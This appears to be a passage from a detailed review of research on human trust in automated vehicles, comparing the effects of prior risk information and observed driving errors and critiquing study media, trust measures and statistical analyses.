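Someone who watches a taxi get stuck at roadworks and then, a minute later, another ride go perfectly can work out what the researchers want to compare. She may then exaggerate the contrast in her ratings, perhaps without meaning to, because that seems to be the right answer. Psychologists call this a demand effect. In the 2025 experiment, the researchers also explained the study's goals to participants at the start, which gave them a further clue.

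The researchers' written evaluations of the two rides may also have influenced participants' ratings. In the table that links to the recordings, the researchers wrote that the bad ride "raises concerns about the system's overall reliability", while in the good one the car "demonstrated confident navigation" and the passenger enjoyed a quiet, spacious cabin. If participants read this before watching, they had been told what to think of each ride and would have rated reliability, risk and how "confident" they felt using words they had just seen. Part of the effect of experience would then be an effect of written information.

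The paper doesn't make clear whether participants received the evaluations. In the caption, the researchers call the table an "information script", their term for the risk texts, which participants did receive. But the column heading is "Description", not "Introduction script" as in the table of risk texts, and in describing the procedure the researchers mention only that participants viewed the recordings. The evaluations are probably the researchers' own notes.

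Demand effects are unlikely to explain the whole drop in trust. In Mishler's simulator experiment, each driver encountered only one version of the roadworks, and trust still fell when the car failed there. Demand effects should also have strengthened the influence of the risk information, but it had little visible effect on ratings of the rides.

Avetisyan and colleagues could check part of this with their existing data. Participants saw the recordings in random order, so the researchers could compare just the first ratings, which participants gave before seeing the other ride. In future experiments, researchers could hide the comparison from participants until the end and then ask them what they thought the study was about.

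### Simulators, test tracks and staged rides

In a fixed simulator, a driver sits in a real or mock-up car that doesn't move, surrounded by screens. She can take control and experiences the simulated consequences. Researchers can repeat the same failure for every driver and let it end in a crash, as it did for 26 of the 42 unwarned drivers in Mishler's study. The equipment costs far more than a screen for showing videos, only a few people can use it at a time, and it makes some of them sick. Because of this sickness, Parkin and colleagues limited their simulator session to two circuits, compared with three on the road.

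A moving simulator adds some of the missing motion. The simulator in *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (2021) stands on a platform that tilts and rotates. It can imitate hard braking by tipping the driver forwards, but it can't reproduce a long stop from motorway speed. The driver also still knows she is safe indoors.

On a test track or closed road, the car and its motion are real, and there is a small amount of real danger. These trials are expensive, take time and lose data. Of the 134 people in the Bristol trial, 110 completed enough circuits in the simulator but only 95 did so on the road, where weather and technical faults disrupted testing. A safety driver sat at the controls throughout. For safety and insurance reasons, members of the team played the cyclist and the pedestrian, with dummies in the child trailer and the pushchair.

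Researchers can also stage an automated ride by hiding a human driver from the passenger. The driver can then make a wrong turn or a hesitant stop on cue on an ordinary street. But this method requires deceiving the passenger, and no ethics committee should let the driver stage a near-collision. The more realistic the medium, the milder the errors researchers can create in it. Ordinary robotaxi rides need no staging, but researchers can't choose when something goes wrong.

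### The same trust test in different media

In *Context-Based Interface Prototyping* (2024), researchers filmed a small automated shuttle as it drove past, picked up a passenger and stopped for a pedestrian. They showed the scene to 42 people from the viewpoint of someone waiting for a ride. A third first saw it as ordinary video on a monitor, a third as 360-degree video in a headset, and a third as a computer-generated copy in a headset. The researchers did not tell participants about the comparison and used only the questionnaire answers given after the first version. The trust scale ran from 1 to 7, and the presence scale (the feeling of being there) ran from 1 to 5.

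| | Video on a monitor | 360-degree video | Computer-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 4.37 | 4.98 | 4.64 |
| Spatial presence | 2.32 | 3.15 | 3.21 |

People felt much less present with the monitor (p < .01), but trust did not differ significantly (p = .55). With only 14 people in each group, the data are compatible with trust being anywhere from about 0.2 points higher to 1.4 points lower on the monitor than in the 360-degree video. In interviews, people mostly explained their trust by how the shuttle behaved, which was the same in every version. But one participant said that on the monitor she had thought the car could gently bump into the pedestrian without harm, and in the headset she realised that this "would not have been a good idea". The shuttle made no errors, and the medium might have mattered more if it had.

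Parkin and colleagues used the same 0-to-10 question on the road and in a fixed simulator, and 76 people completed both.

| Event | Road | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Empty zebra crossing | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| Zebra crossing with a pedestrian | 8.1 | 8.2 |
| Overtaking a parked car | 7.8 | 7.9 |
| The same, after giving way to a cyclist | 8.3 | 7.9 |
| Turning into an empty side road | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| The same, after giving way to a pedestrian | 8.0 | 8.0 |
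| The same, after giving way to a cyclist | 8.2 | 8.2 |

The researchers had expected more trust in the simulator, where nothing can go wrong, but average trust was slightly lower there. Trust differed significantly in only two events. One was the empty crossing, which always came first and followed a noisy acceleration that startled people in the simulator. The other was overtaking with a cyclist approaching.

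The second difference is only 0.4 points, but it would lead a researcher who used only a simulator to conclude that giving way to the cyclist has no effect on trust. On the road, seeing the car give way raised trust by half a point compared with overtaking on an empty road. In the simulator it made no difference, and the contrast between the two media was significant (p < .001). The comparison isn't perfect, because the cyclists and pedestrians stood on the footway during the road trial but sat in the car in the simulator.

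An experiment on belief and experience compares the sizes of two effects, so its result can be wrong even if the medium produces accurate average levels of trust. Neither of these teams showed participants an error or gave them alarming information beforehand, so we can't tell from their results whether using a headset or a real road instead of a monitor would change Avetisyan and colleagues' result.

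### What video does well

Everyone who watches a recording sees the same event at the same moment. In a simulator, a driver who takes over early never sees what the car would have done, so cautious and trusting drivers end up with different evidence. Video can show a crash without putting anyone at risk and reach people who will never visit a laboratory. Zhang and colleagues showed their videos to 443 drivers, while most of the simulator experiments described so far had between 28 and 122 participants, many of them students.

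People watching ordinary video may even pay closer attention to the vehicle. In the shuttle study, 12 of the 14 people who first saw the scene on a monitor correctly interpreted several of the shuttle's light signals, compared with nine who first saw the 360-degree video and six who first saw the computer-generated version, where the surroundings distracted them. The researchers recommend ordinary video for narrow questions about what a vehicle does or displays, and headsets for questions about the whole situation. The 2025 experiment also used video, which is well suited to correcting that experiment's most serious weakness because it is the cheapest way to show dozens of different errors.

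| Medium | Claims it can support | Claims that need another medium |
|---|---|---|
| One recording per condition | People trust the vehicle in one recording more than the vehicle in the other | Errors in general lower trust by a given amount |
| Many matched recordings | Which visible errors lower viewers' trust, and how much this varies between scenes | How people react to danger, or whether they would take control |
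| Fixed simulator | How drivers supervise and take over, including after severe failures | The effect of motion and real danger |
| Moving simulator | The same, plus some effects of rough or smooth driving | The effect of real danger |
| Test track or closed road | Trust in a real vehicle during a few planned, safe events | The effect of severe failures or of ordinary traffic |
| Staged ride on a public road | How passengers who believe the car is driving itself react to mild errors | The effect of severe failures, or how often real vehicles make errors |

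## Measuring trust by ratings, behaviour and bodily signals

Most researchers who compare belief with experience ask people to rate their trust. They can also observe behaviour, such as whether people take control, or record bodily signals such as heart rate. In one experiment, ratings and behaviour led to opposite conclusions. Participants' ratings depended on how well the car was driving at the time, while their decisions about taking control depended on what they had seen earlier.

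### Opposite results from ratings and decisions

In that experiment, Ayoub and colleagues also used their matched clips of a simulated Level 3 car to create a first impression. Before the 20 clips in each session, the 42 students watched ten introductory ones. For half the students, the car handled all ten situations safely, which the team intended to produce overtrust. For the other half, it failed in all ten, which was intended to produce undertrust. In the 20 clips that followed, the car succeeded 95%, 80% or 70% of the time, depending on the session.

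The introductory clips had a large immediate effect. On the seven-point STS-AD, average trust was below 2 after ten failures and above 5 after ten successes. But the groups moved much closer together after one more clip. In the 70% session, for example, average trust rose from 1.56 to 3.30 in the group that had seen failures and fell from 5.45 to 4.33 in the group that had seen successes. The team's graphs average neighbouring clips, so the real change may have been less sudden. Over all 20 clips, ratings depended strongly on the success rate (F(2,80) = 144.8, p < .001) but not significantly on the introductory clips (F(1,40) = 0.92, p = .344).

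Each clip also paused for nine seconds before the car responded to the situation, and students said whether they wanted to take control. After seeing what the car did, they could change their answer. The team calculated two measures from these decisions. The agreement fraction is the share of clips in which a student's initial decision matched the outcome, meaning she let the car drive and it handled the situation, or she asked for control and it failed. The switch fraction is the share of clips in which she changed her decision after seeing the outcome.

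Suppose a student watches ten clips, and the car copes in eight and fails in two. She asks for control in three clips, and the car fails in one of those. She was right to let the car drive in six clips and right to ask for control in one, so her agreement fraction is 7/10. After seeing the outcomes, she withdraws her two unnecessary requests and wishes she had taken control in the other clip where the car failed, so her switch fraction is 3/10.

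| Measure | Effect of the introductory clips | Effect of the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| STS-AD ratings | F(1,40) = 0.92, p = .344 | F(2,80) = 144.8, p < .001 |
| Agreement fraction | F(1,40) = 8.55, p = .006 | F(2,80) = 0.50, p = .61 |
| Switch fraction | F(1,40) = 10.05, p = .003 | F(2,80) = 1.89, p = .158 |

Students who had seen ten successes agreed with the car more often, and those who had seen ten failures changed their decisions more often. (The paper's abstract reverses the second finding, but its results and discussion agree with each other.) A researcher who used only ratings would conclude that current performance outweighs earlier impressions, while one who used only the decisions would conclude the opposite.

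The order of the questions explains part of this contrast. Students decided whether to take control before they saw what the car would do, based only on earlier clips. They rated their trust just after the car had succeeded or failed. These ratings fell sharply after a single failure and rose again after the next success, so the success rate could change the average rating without changing anyone's general opinion of the car. If students always gave a 5 after a success and a 2 after a failure, 19 successes and one failure would average 4.85, while 14 successes and six failures would average 4.1. Comparing only the ratings that followed successful clips would show whether frequent failures had also lowered trust more generally.

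The agreement fraction has a different problem. It depends on how well students predict the outcome as well as on how much they trust the car. A student who trusted the car completely and never asked for control would score 95%, 80% and 70% in the three sessions, matching the car's success rates. A student who asked for control whenever the weather was bad would score at least 85% in every session, because all the failures happened in bad weather and only three of the successes did. If many students used the weather as a cue, that could explain why agreement did not vary with the success rate. It could also explain why agreement was similar in the two groups during the introductory clips, when the car failed every time for one group and never for the other.

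Ayoub and colleagues concluded that the behavioural measures were not good at detecting changes in trust caused by the car's performance. They interpreted switching as a sign that students rejected the car's decisions and relied on themselves. But a student who expects a failure, sees a success and withdraws her request has changed her mind because of how the car performed. More switching in the group that had seen failures may therefore show that those students were learning from experience.

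The team adapted both measures from *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019), which defined them differently. Participants in that study predicted whether a speed dater would want to see a date again, saw a computer model's prediction and could then revise their own. The agreement fraction was the share of final predictions that matched the model's. The switch fraction was the share of initial disagreements in which the participant then adopted the model's prediction, so more switching meant more reliance. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) treats this kind of switching as the stricter measure because it requires a deliberate act. Papantonis and Belle (2023) point out in *Why not both* that agreement can be a coincidence when people reach the same answer using only their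 own knowledge.

With the original definitions, ratings and behaviour gave similar results. Yin and colleagues told some of their 1,994 participants that the model was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate and told the others nothing, but everyone saw the same predictions. At first, this information accounted for 6.1% of the variation in switching and 4.9% of the variation in trust ratings. After participants learned that the model had been right 80% of the time so far, the figures fell to 1.4% and 0.8%, both still statistically significant. Experience weakened the effect of prior information on both measures but did not remove it. However, participants gave both trust ratings at the end of the experiment, so what they learned halfway through may have affected their memory of their initial trust. The task also differed from riding in an automated vehicle because a wrong guess about a date puts nobody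 in danger.

The introductory clips in Ayoub and colleagues' experiment gave participants experience rather than information about risk, so the experiment compares earlier experience with later experience. At most, it suggests that an early impression can keep affecting decisions after it stops affecting ratings. Reading a news report about crashes might have a weaker effect than watching ten failures.

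### The six items of the STS-AD

The statements in the STS-AD are also more about performance than prior belief. Participants rate their agreement with six statements, paraphrased here from the version in *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022). The last column shows whether the introductory clips affected ratings of each item in the experiment by Ayoub and colleagues.

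| Topic | Statement | Effect of the introductory clips |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | I trusted the automation here | Significant (p = .045) |
| Performance | I would have driven better than the vehicle | Not significant |
| Other activities | The vehicle drove well enough for me to do something else | Not significant |
| Risk | The situation was risky | Not significant |
| Judgement | The vehicle's judgement was safe | Significant (p = .040) |
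| Reaction | The vehicle reacted appropriately to its surroundings | Not significant |

Only one item mentions trust. The items on performance, judgement and reaction are all about how the vehicle has just driven, so someone who has watched a taxi block the road will probably disagree that it reacted appropriately, whatever they believed about automated vehicles beforehand.

Holthausen (2020), in *Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)*, designed a questionnaire to measure trust in a particular situation. Part of her evidence that the scale works is that people gave different scores after a video of a near-failure than after videos without one. Because the scale is designed to detect differences between drives, it is a poor choice as the only measure when comparing how a drive and a prior belief affect trust.

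Averaging the six items can also hide an effect of belief. If a warning lowers the rating on the trust item by 1.5 points and leaves the other five unchanged, the average falls by only 0.25 points. That is about the same as the gap between the high-risk and low-risk groups in Avetisyan and colleagues' experiment. Nothing in their results suggests that a single item produced the gap, but they could check by reporting the items separately.

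In the item-by-item results from Ayoub and colleagues, the success rate affected ratings on all six items, and the introductory clips also affected those on trust and judgement. The judgement result does not fit a neat division between items about belief and items about performance. Students who had seen failures may have judged the same manoeuvre more harshly, as one would expect from Lee and See's account of predisposition. But both p-values for the clips are close to .05, and the team tested six items, so this is only weak evidence. Ayoub and colleagues suggest that the simple animations may have made it hard for students to assess the vehicle's performance, the risk and the other items.

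Situational trust is closely related to more general trust in a system. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) asked 1,485 people to watch one video of an automated car and one of a chatbot, one of which performed well and the other badly. Scores on the STS-AD, or on its equivalent for the chatbot, correlated at .85 with the trust items in Jian, Bisantz and Drury's questionnaire. The questionnaires may still not be interchangeable. Scores on both fall when a machine fails, and the correlation combines good and bad performances, so it could be this high even if a warning affected the two scores differently.

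Scharowski and colleagues also found that trust and distrust were better described as two separate attitudes than as opposite ends of one scale. The two correlated at −.70, so a person could still be high or low on both. A warning about crashes might make people more wary without much reducing their confidence in what the car does well. The STS-AD produces a single trust score, so it could miss such a change.

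### Ratings during and after a drive

To find out when trust changes, researchers have to ask during the drive, usually with one short question. Ebinger and colleagues did this over an intercom. In *TRUCE-AV* (2025), participants rated their trust when prompted by a message on the simulator's console, ten times in one drive and seven in the next, while the car kept driving. A full questionnaire requires pausing the drive or waiting until it ends. By then, faulty recall and the outcome of the task can affect the answers, as *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference* notes.

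A single question is less precise than a questionnaire and gives no information about the reasons for an answer. Scharowski and colleagues advise against single questions in general, although they used one themselves to check how risky their videos seemed. Repeating the question improves precision. If each answer has an independent random error of one point, the average of eight answers has an error of 1/√8, or about 0.35 points. Repetition does not help if a driver misunderstands the question, for example by rating how much she enjoys the ride. Frequent questions may also make people think more about the car's reliability.

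When comparing the effects of belief and experience on trust, the timing of a rating matters more than the number of items. A rating taken before anything has happened can reflect only belief, while one taken just after an abrupt stop is most likely to show the effect of experience. Asking the same question before the drive, during an uneventful stretch, after an error and again some time later would show how quickly the influence of belief fades. Unlike the study by Avetisyan and colleagues, *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* used the same trust questionnaire before and after every drive. It also recorded where drivers looked and how they responded to system failures.

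### Gaze, take-overs and response times

Eye tracking does not interrupt the drive, and people are less likely to adjust their gaze to please an experimenter than to adjust a rating. Drivers who trust the automation tend to look at the road less. In *Effects of automation trust in drivers' visual distraction during automation*, drivers with high trust spent more time watching videos, while those with low trust scanned the areas relevant to driving more often. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* cautions that a glance is informative only when it depends on trust in the automation. A driver may watch the road because she likes the view or because reading makes her carsick.

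The link between trust and behaviour can also be weak. *Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles* reports nine correlations between pedestrians' trust and how much they looked at approaching automated vehicles, across three driving styles and three stages of the pedestrians' task. The correlations ranged from 0.00 to −0.34, and only two were significant. Even the strongest accounts for only about 12% of the variation in how much pedestrians looked at the vehicles.

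Gaze and ratings can also change at different speeds. After an automation failure, drivers in Ebinger and colleagues' study took longer to regain trust than to lose it, but their attention to the road returned to normal as quickly as it had risen. A researcher who used gaze alone would conclude that the failure had a briefer effect than the ratings showed.

Whether a driver takes control seems a more direct test of trust, but it is a yes-or-no decision. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out that behaviour alone would not distinguish two drivers who both leave the system on, although one thinks highly of it and the other does not. A nervous driver may even leave the system on when she distrusts it, because she trusts her own driving less.

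Drivers' response time to a take-over request depends on skill and readiness as well as trust, though researchers sometimes treat a slow response as a sign of trust. Körber and colleagues' experiment fits that interpretation, since drivers who had received the trust-promoting introduction took over later. In the experiment on familiarisation tours, however, people who had practised take-overs both responded faster and trusted the automation more than people with no introduction.

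### Heart rate and skin conductance in the 2025 experiment

Avetisyan and colleagues supplemented the ratings with heart rate and skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly because of excitement or stress.

Averaged over each whole recording, heart rate was higher during the ride with errors (F(1,67) = 5.83, p = .019). The risk information had no significant effect on heart rate (p = .636) and did not significantly change the effect of the errors (p = .847). Neither errors nor information significantly affected skin conductance (p = .479 and p = .618). The heart rate results are therefore consistent with the ratings, but the effect of errors was much smaller (partial eta squared = .080 for heart rate, compared with .548 for perceived risk).

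A viewer's faster heartbeat shows arousal, which may come from fear, curiosity or annoyance. Studies reviewed in *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) found that heart rate rose during events in automated driving, but did not determine how much perceived risk a given rise indicates. So a difference of a few beats per minute can't be converted into points on a trust scale.

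When Avetisyan and colleagues divided the recordings into ten-second segments, the risk information did seem to matter. They compared the high-risk and low-risk groups in each segment, leaving out the control group, and interpreted the graphs by eye. When the taxi began to make navigation errors, heart rate rose in the low-risk group and fell in the high-risk group. The low-risk group's heart rate was also higher near the end of the ride. The researchers write that this confirms that prior risk perception affects how sensitive people are to failures. If so, reassuring information made errors more upsetting, although this effect did not show up in the trust ratings.

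But testing every segment separately produces false positives. At a threshold of p < .05, about one comparison in 20 will be significant by chance even if the information has no effect. The recording with errors has about 87 segments, so we would expect around four such results in heart rate alone. If the segments were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.95⁸⁷ ≈ 0.99

and with both recordings and both bodily signals, about 326 comparisons would produce around 16 false positives. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which for 87 segments gives 0.05/87, or about .0006. Ebinger and colleagues corrected their multiple comparisons in this way, but Avetisyan and colleagues report no correction. The same rule would set the threshold for the six STS-AD items at about .008, which neither of the two significant items in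 Ayoub and colleagues' experiment would meet.

A false-positive rate of one in 20 can't fully explain the results, because the team reports significant differences in nearly all segments of the error-free ride. There may be so many partly because the segments are not independent. Heart rate changes gradually, and the team smoothed the data over ten seconds, so a single chance difference between the groups could last for several segments and look like a sustained reaction.

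The heart rate differences are also suspiciously small for significant results. In one stretch of the error-free ride, heart rate was 88 to 91 beats per minute in the high-risk group and 84 to 86 in the low-risk group. If people's heart rates vary with a standard deviation of 10 beats, a difference between two groups of 23 would have to be about six beats to reach significance, and most of this range falls short of that. Adjusting for each person's resting heart rate would lower the threshold. But the tests may also have counted many readings from the same person as if they came from different people, which would make almost any difference significant. The skin conductance results raise the same doubt, because the researchers describe consistently higher readings in the low-risk group during errors, significant in most segments, yet the averages for the whole ride did not differ significantly.

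The team chose its explanations after seeing the graphs, and those explanations could fit many patterns. When heart rate fell in the high-risk group during the error-free ride, the researchers suggested that good performance was overcoming the warning. When it stayed higher in the low-risk group, they suggested that traffic had exceeded those participants' expectations. They could have explained the opposite pattern just as easily by lingering fear in the high-risk group and calm in the low-risk group.

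A more convincing analysis would name a few events in advance, such as the abrupt turn, and compare the three groups on how much each person's heart rate changed from before the event to after it. To test longer stretches, the researchers could randomly shuffle the participants' group labels thousands of times and see how often chance produces an equally long run of differences. They should also rely more on skin conductance for brief events, since heart rate must be measured for longer to be reliable.

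### Recent work with brain activity and eye tracking

Researchers are now combining more signals. In *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (2025), participants in a driving simulator reported their current trust while sensors recorded heart rate, skin conductance, eye movements and blood oxygen in the brain. In *Physiological Assessment of Driver Trust in Automated Vehicles Under Distinct Driving Styles* (July 2026), Li, Hu and colleagues recorded electrical brain activity and tracked eye movements while 13 participants supervised a simulated car that drove the same route normally, aggressively and hesitantly.

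On a trust questionnaire after each drive, aggressive driving lowered trust compared with normal driving (p < .01), while hesitant driving made no significant difference (p = .77). Eye tracking, however, recorded the most long looks (over 400 milliseconds) in the hesitant drive, with an average of 201, compared with 134 in the aggressive drive and 115 in the normal one. The team suggests that the increase during hesitant driving may reflect reduced trust. But the hesitant car drove slowly and made long stops, so participants probably had more time to take long looks. Their average look was also shorter in the hesitant drive than in the normal one (549 milliseconds, against 600).

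Brain activity over the frontal region fell in both the aggressive and the hesitant drive, although only the aggressive drive lowered trust ratings. The researchers note that activity in this region is associated with mental effort, so the change may reflect the effort of supervising a car that drives oddly. They call their results preliminary, and with 13 participants the experiment could reliably detect only large effects. The experiment also varied only how the car drove. To compare prior belief with experience, researchers would have to warn some participants before the drive and state in advance which signal the warning should change and when.

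## Calculating which influence is larger

The means and standard deviations that Avetisyan and colleagues published are enough to compare the effects of errors and information without using their regression. Errors lowered trust by about 1.85 points.

The effect of information is the low-risk group's mean minus the high-risk group's, which is 3.49 − 3.22 = 0.27 points for the ride with errors and 5.35 − 5.12 = 0.23 points for the ride without. Dividing each difference by the typical spread of ratings within the groups (0.84 points with errors and 0.58 without) gives standardised differences of about 0.3 and 0.4, which psychologists would usually call small to medium.

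Warning and reassurance each contributed about half of this gap. Averaged over both rides, trust was just over a tenth of a point lower in the high-risk group than in the control group, and just over a tenth of a point higher in the low-risk group. The comparison that matters most for alarming news is between the warning and control groups, and an experiment with only those two groups would have had to detect an effect about half as large.

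### Uncertainty in the effect of information

Each participant gave two trust ratings, so the simplest way to get one estimate is to average them. If s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two ratings in a group and r is the correlation between them, then

variance of the average = (s₁² + s₂² + 2 × r × s₁ × s₂) / 4

The paper doesn't report r, but the standard error it gives for the effect of performance (0.12) implies a value of about 0.2. A value of 0.3 is slightly more cautious. It gives standard deviations of 0.53 in the high-risk group and 0.62 in the low-risk group. With about 23 people in each,

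standard error = √((0.53² + 0.62²) / 23) = 0.17

The average effect of information is therefore 0.25 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.6. Choosing any value of r from 0 to 0.6 moves each end of the interval by only about 0.04.

These figures support the claim that errors had the larger effect here. The difference between the two effects is 1.6 points, with an interval of roughly 1.2 to 2.0. The interval accounts for random variation in who took part, but not in which two recordings the team chose.

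The data do not support the claim that prior beliefs had no effect, because they are compatible with an effect of nearly 0.6 points, about a third of the effect of errors. If the true effect were 0.25 points, an experiment of this size would find it statistically significant only about 30% of the time. The true effect would have to be about half a point for that chance to reach 80%.

The information explained 43% of the variation in initial trust, so the high-risk and low-risk groups differed by about two standard deviations before the rides. Errors changed ratings of the rides by about 2.3 standard deviations. Each treatment therefore had a similar effect on the questionnaire that immediately followed it. Standard deviations on different questionnaires are only roughly comparable, but this similarity suggests that the outcome depended heavily on asking about the ride rather than about automated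 vehicles in general.

### Testing for the absence of a meaningful effect

Psychologists often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles from ten journals and estimated that 76% to 85% of those discussing a non-significant finding treated it as showing no effect. Avetisyan and colleagues are more careful in their conclusion, writing that risk perception "plays a lesser role".

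An equivalence test can provide evidence that an effect is too small to matter. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the usual procedure, which consists of two one-sided tests. One tests whether the data rule out a positive effect at least as large as the smallest one that matters, and the other does the same for a negative effect. If the data rule out both, researchers can treat the effect as negligible. Equivalently, they can check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the smallest negative and positive effects that matter.

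Suppose a transport agency would keep its briefings only if they changed trust by at least 0.3 points. For the 2025 data, the two test statistics are

(0.25 + 0.3) / 0.17 = 3.2 and (0.25 − 0.3) / 0.17 = −0.3

and each has to be further from zero than about 1.7. The first one is, so the data rule out the possibility that reassurance lowered trust by 0.3 points or more. The second is not, so reassurance may have raised trust by that much. The 90% interval runs from −0.04 to 0.54 and extends well past the upper bound. In Lakens's terms the result is undetermined, because the data show neither that the effect differs from zero nor that it is negligible.

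The answer depends on the bounds, so researchers have to justify them. In *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) suggest asking what difference would still support the theory or change practice. Trust researchers have no fixed standard like that of drug regulators, who count a generic medicine as equivalent to the original if the 90% interval for the ratio of the two drugs' absorption in the body lies between 0.80 and 1.25.

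When there is no other basis for setting the bounds, Lakens proposes using the smallest effect that the study has enough participants to detect. The drawback is that small studies get wide bounds. For the 2025 experiment, the bound would be about half a point, and the test would still narrowly fail.

### Why adjusting for initial trust distorts the comparison

The team's own coefficient for risk information, −0.04, looks much closer to zero than the raw gap of 0.25, partly because the team adjusted for initial learned trust. This adjustment removes any effect the information had by changing that trust.

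It can also introduce a new bias. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary civics course that makes some pupils more interested in politics. If researchers then compare only pupils whose interest is low, those who took the course are unusually hard to interest in politics, while the rest include many whom the course would have interested. The course could then appear to reduce voting even if it increased it.

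If a participant in the trust experiment's high-risk group had the same initial trust as one in the low-risk group, the first is probably more trusting by temperament, because the first had been warned and the second reassured. If a trusting temperament also raises trust after the rides, comparing the two makes the warning seem to have reduced trust less than it did.

An example with invented numbers shows how far this can go. Suppose that:

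- receiving reassurance instead of a warning raises initial trust by one point;
- each point of initial trust adds 0.25 points to trust after the rides;
- each point by which a person is naturally more trusting adds a further 0.1.

Reassuring people rather than warning them then raises their trust after the rides by 0.25 points. But if a reassured person and a warned person have the same initial trust, the warned person is naturally more trusting by a full point. The adjusted analysis therefore gives an effect of −0.1, as if reassurance had lowered trust.

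Avetisyan and colleagues also adjusted for dispositional trust, which they had measured before participants received the information. This should reduce the bias, but could remove it only if the questionnaire captured everything about a person that affects both ratings. Montgomery and colleagues show that such a bias can be of any size and in either direction. They found that in 35 of 75 experiments in three leading political science journals, researchers had adjusted for a variable that the treatment could have changed, or had dropped participants based on such a variable.

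The adjusted coefficient is also imprecise. Its p-value of .745 implies a standard error of about 0.12, so its 95% interval is about −0.28 to 0.20. The team reports a single coefficient for three groups, probably because it treated them as equal steps on a scale of risk. If so, the interval for the difference between the two extreme groups is twice as wide, from −0.56 to 0.40. Part of this uncertainty comes from the adjustment, because initial trust and risk information overlap so much that including both widens the standard error by about a third.

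The coefficient for initial trust is printed with a minus sign (−0.249), but the team describes it as positive. The raw means also help to show which is right. In a regression of this kind, the raw gap between groups roughly equals the adjusted effect of information plus the part that passes through initial trust. The raw gap is 0.25 points and the adjusted effect is at most 0.08 in either direction, so the part that passes through initial trust must be between about 0.17 and 0.33. The low-risk group had higher initial trust, which could raise its later ratings only if the coefficient were positive, so the minus sign is probably a misprint. Chance differences between the groups in driving experience or temperament could make this inference wrong, but they would have to be fairly large.

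If the sign is positive, most of the quarter-point gap passed through the variable that the team held constant.

### Different precision for the two effects

Every participant saw both rides but received only one kind of information, so the standard error is smaller for the effect of performance (0.12) than for the effect of information (0.17). If each participant had watched only one ride, with 35 people per recording, the standard error for performance would have been about 0.19.

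Most of this gain comes from using every participant twice. The correlation between a person's two ratings is only 0.2, so comparing people with themselves removes about a fifth of the variance. The team also excluded five of its 75 recruits because of problems with their heart rate and skin conductance measurements, although the trust ratings didn't depend on those measurements.

Studies in which each person experiences every condition need extra assumptions. List (2025), in *The Experimentalist Looks Within*, identifies three: everyone stays in the study, responses do not change merely because time passes, and earlier treatments have no lasting effect. He considers the third the hardest to satisfy, and it is doubtful here because each ride may have changed how the next one seemed. Varying the order does not solve this, since the contrast between the rides increases the difference between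 their ratings whichever comes first.

Analysing only the first ride each person watched would avoid the problem and reduce demand effects. The standard errors would then be about 0.19 for performance and 0.21 for information, so the two estimates would be almost equally precise. Any effect of information would also be more likely to show, because participants would have seen only one ride after receiving it. However, the analysis would have less power, and the true effect of information would have to be about 0.6 points for an 80% chance of detecting it.

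### How the answer depends on the amount of each influence

More participants would make these estimates more precise, but no sample size could show that experience outweighs belief in general. Which influence is larger depends on how firmly people hold the belief and how much experience the study gives them.

The updating rule that compared a student's opinion with a lorry driver's makes this dependence exact. It treats a belief as if it came from a number of earlier rides, a of them successful and b unsuccessful. (Statisticians call the corresponding probability curve a Beta distribution.) Suppose two people both expect 90% of rides to go well. One holds this belief as firmly as if she had taken 20 rides, so a = 18 and b = 2. For the other it is worth only two rides, so a = 1.8 and b = 0.2. Both then see one failure:

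firm belief: 18 / (20 + 1) = 86%

weak belief: 1.8 / (2 + 1) = 60%

The same failure lowers one expectation by four percentage points and the other by 30.

To find the weight of the prior, let n be the number of rides observed and s the number of successes among them. The new expectation is an average of the old expectation and the observed success rate:

(a + s) / (a + b + n) = w × a / (a + b) + (1 − w) × s / n

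where w = (a + b) / (a + b + n)

The weight w is the share of the new expectation that comes from the prior. If the prior counts as much as 20 rides, w is 95% after one ride, 50% after 20 and 17% after 100. If the prior counts as much as two rides, w is 67%, 9% and 2% after the same numbers of rides.

Suppose a warned person expects 70% of rides to go well, a reassured person expects 90%, and both then see the same single ride. The table shows the gap between their expectations afterwards, and how much either person's expectation would differ depending on whether the ride succeeded or failed.

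| What the belief is worth | Gap left by the information | Difference between a failure and a success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 rides | 13 points | 33 points |
| 5 rides | 17 points | 17 points |
| 20 rides | 19 points | 5 points |

In this model, experience outweighs belief when the number of rides observed, multiplied by the difference in their success rates, is greater than the number of rides the belief is equivalent to, multiplied by the difference in prior expectations. The design of the 2025 experiment favoured experience because it contrasted a bad ride with a good one, the largest possible difference in performance, and compared that effect with the effect of information participants had received minutes earlier.

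The model is greatly simplified. It counts a missed turn and a collision equally, and it leaves out the effect of predisposition on how people interpret a ride. That effect would make prior beliefs last longer than the formula predicts.

### Models fitted to people's trust

Researchers have fitted models of this kind to real trust ratings. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, let the starting values a and b differ from person to person and gave successes and failures separate weights, here called S and F:

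predicted trust = (a + S × successes) / (a + b + S × successes + F × failures)

The data came from 39 people who controlled four simulated drones while the drones' software warned of possible threats. The warnings were set to be 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For most people F was larger than S, so a failure generally changed trust more than a success did.

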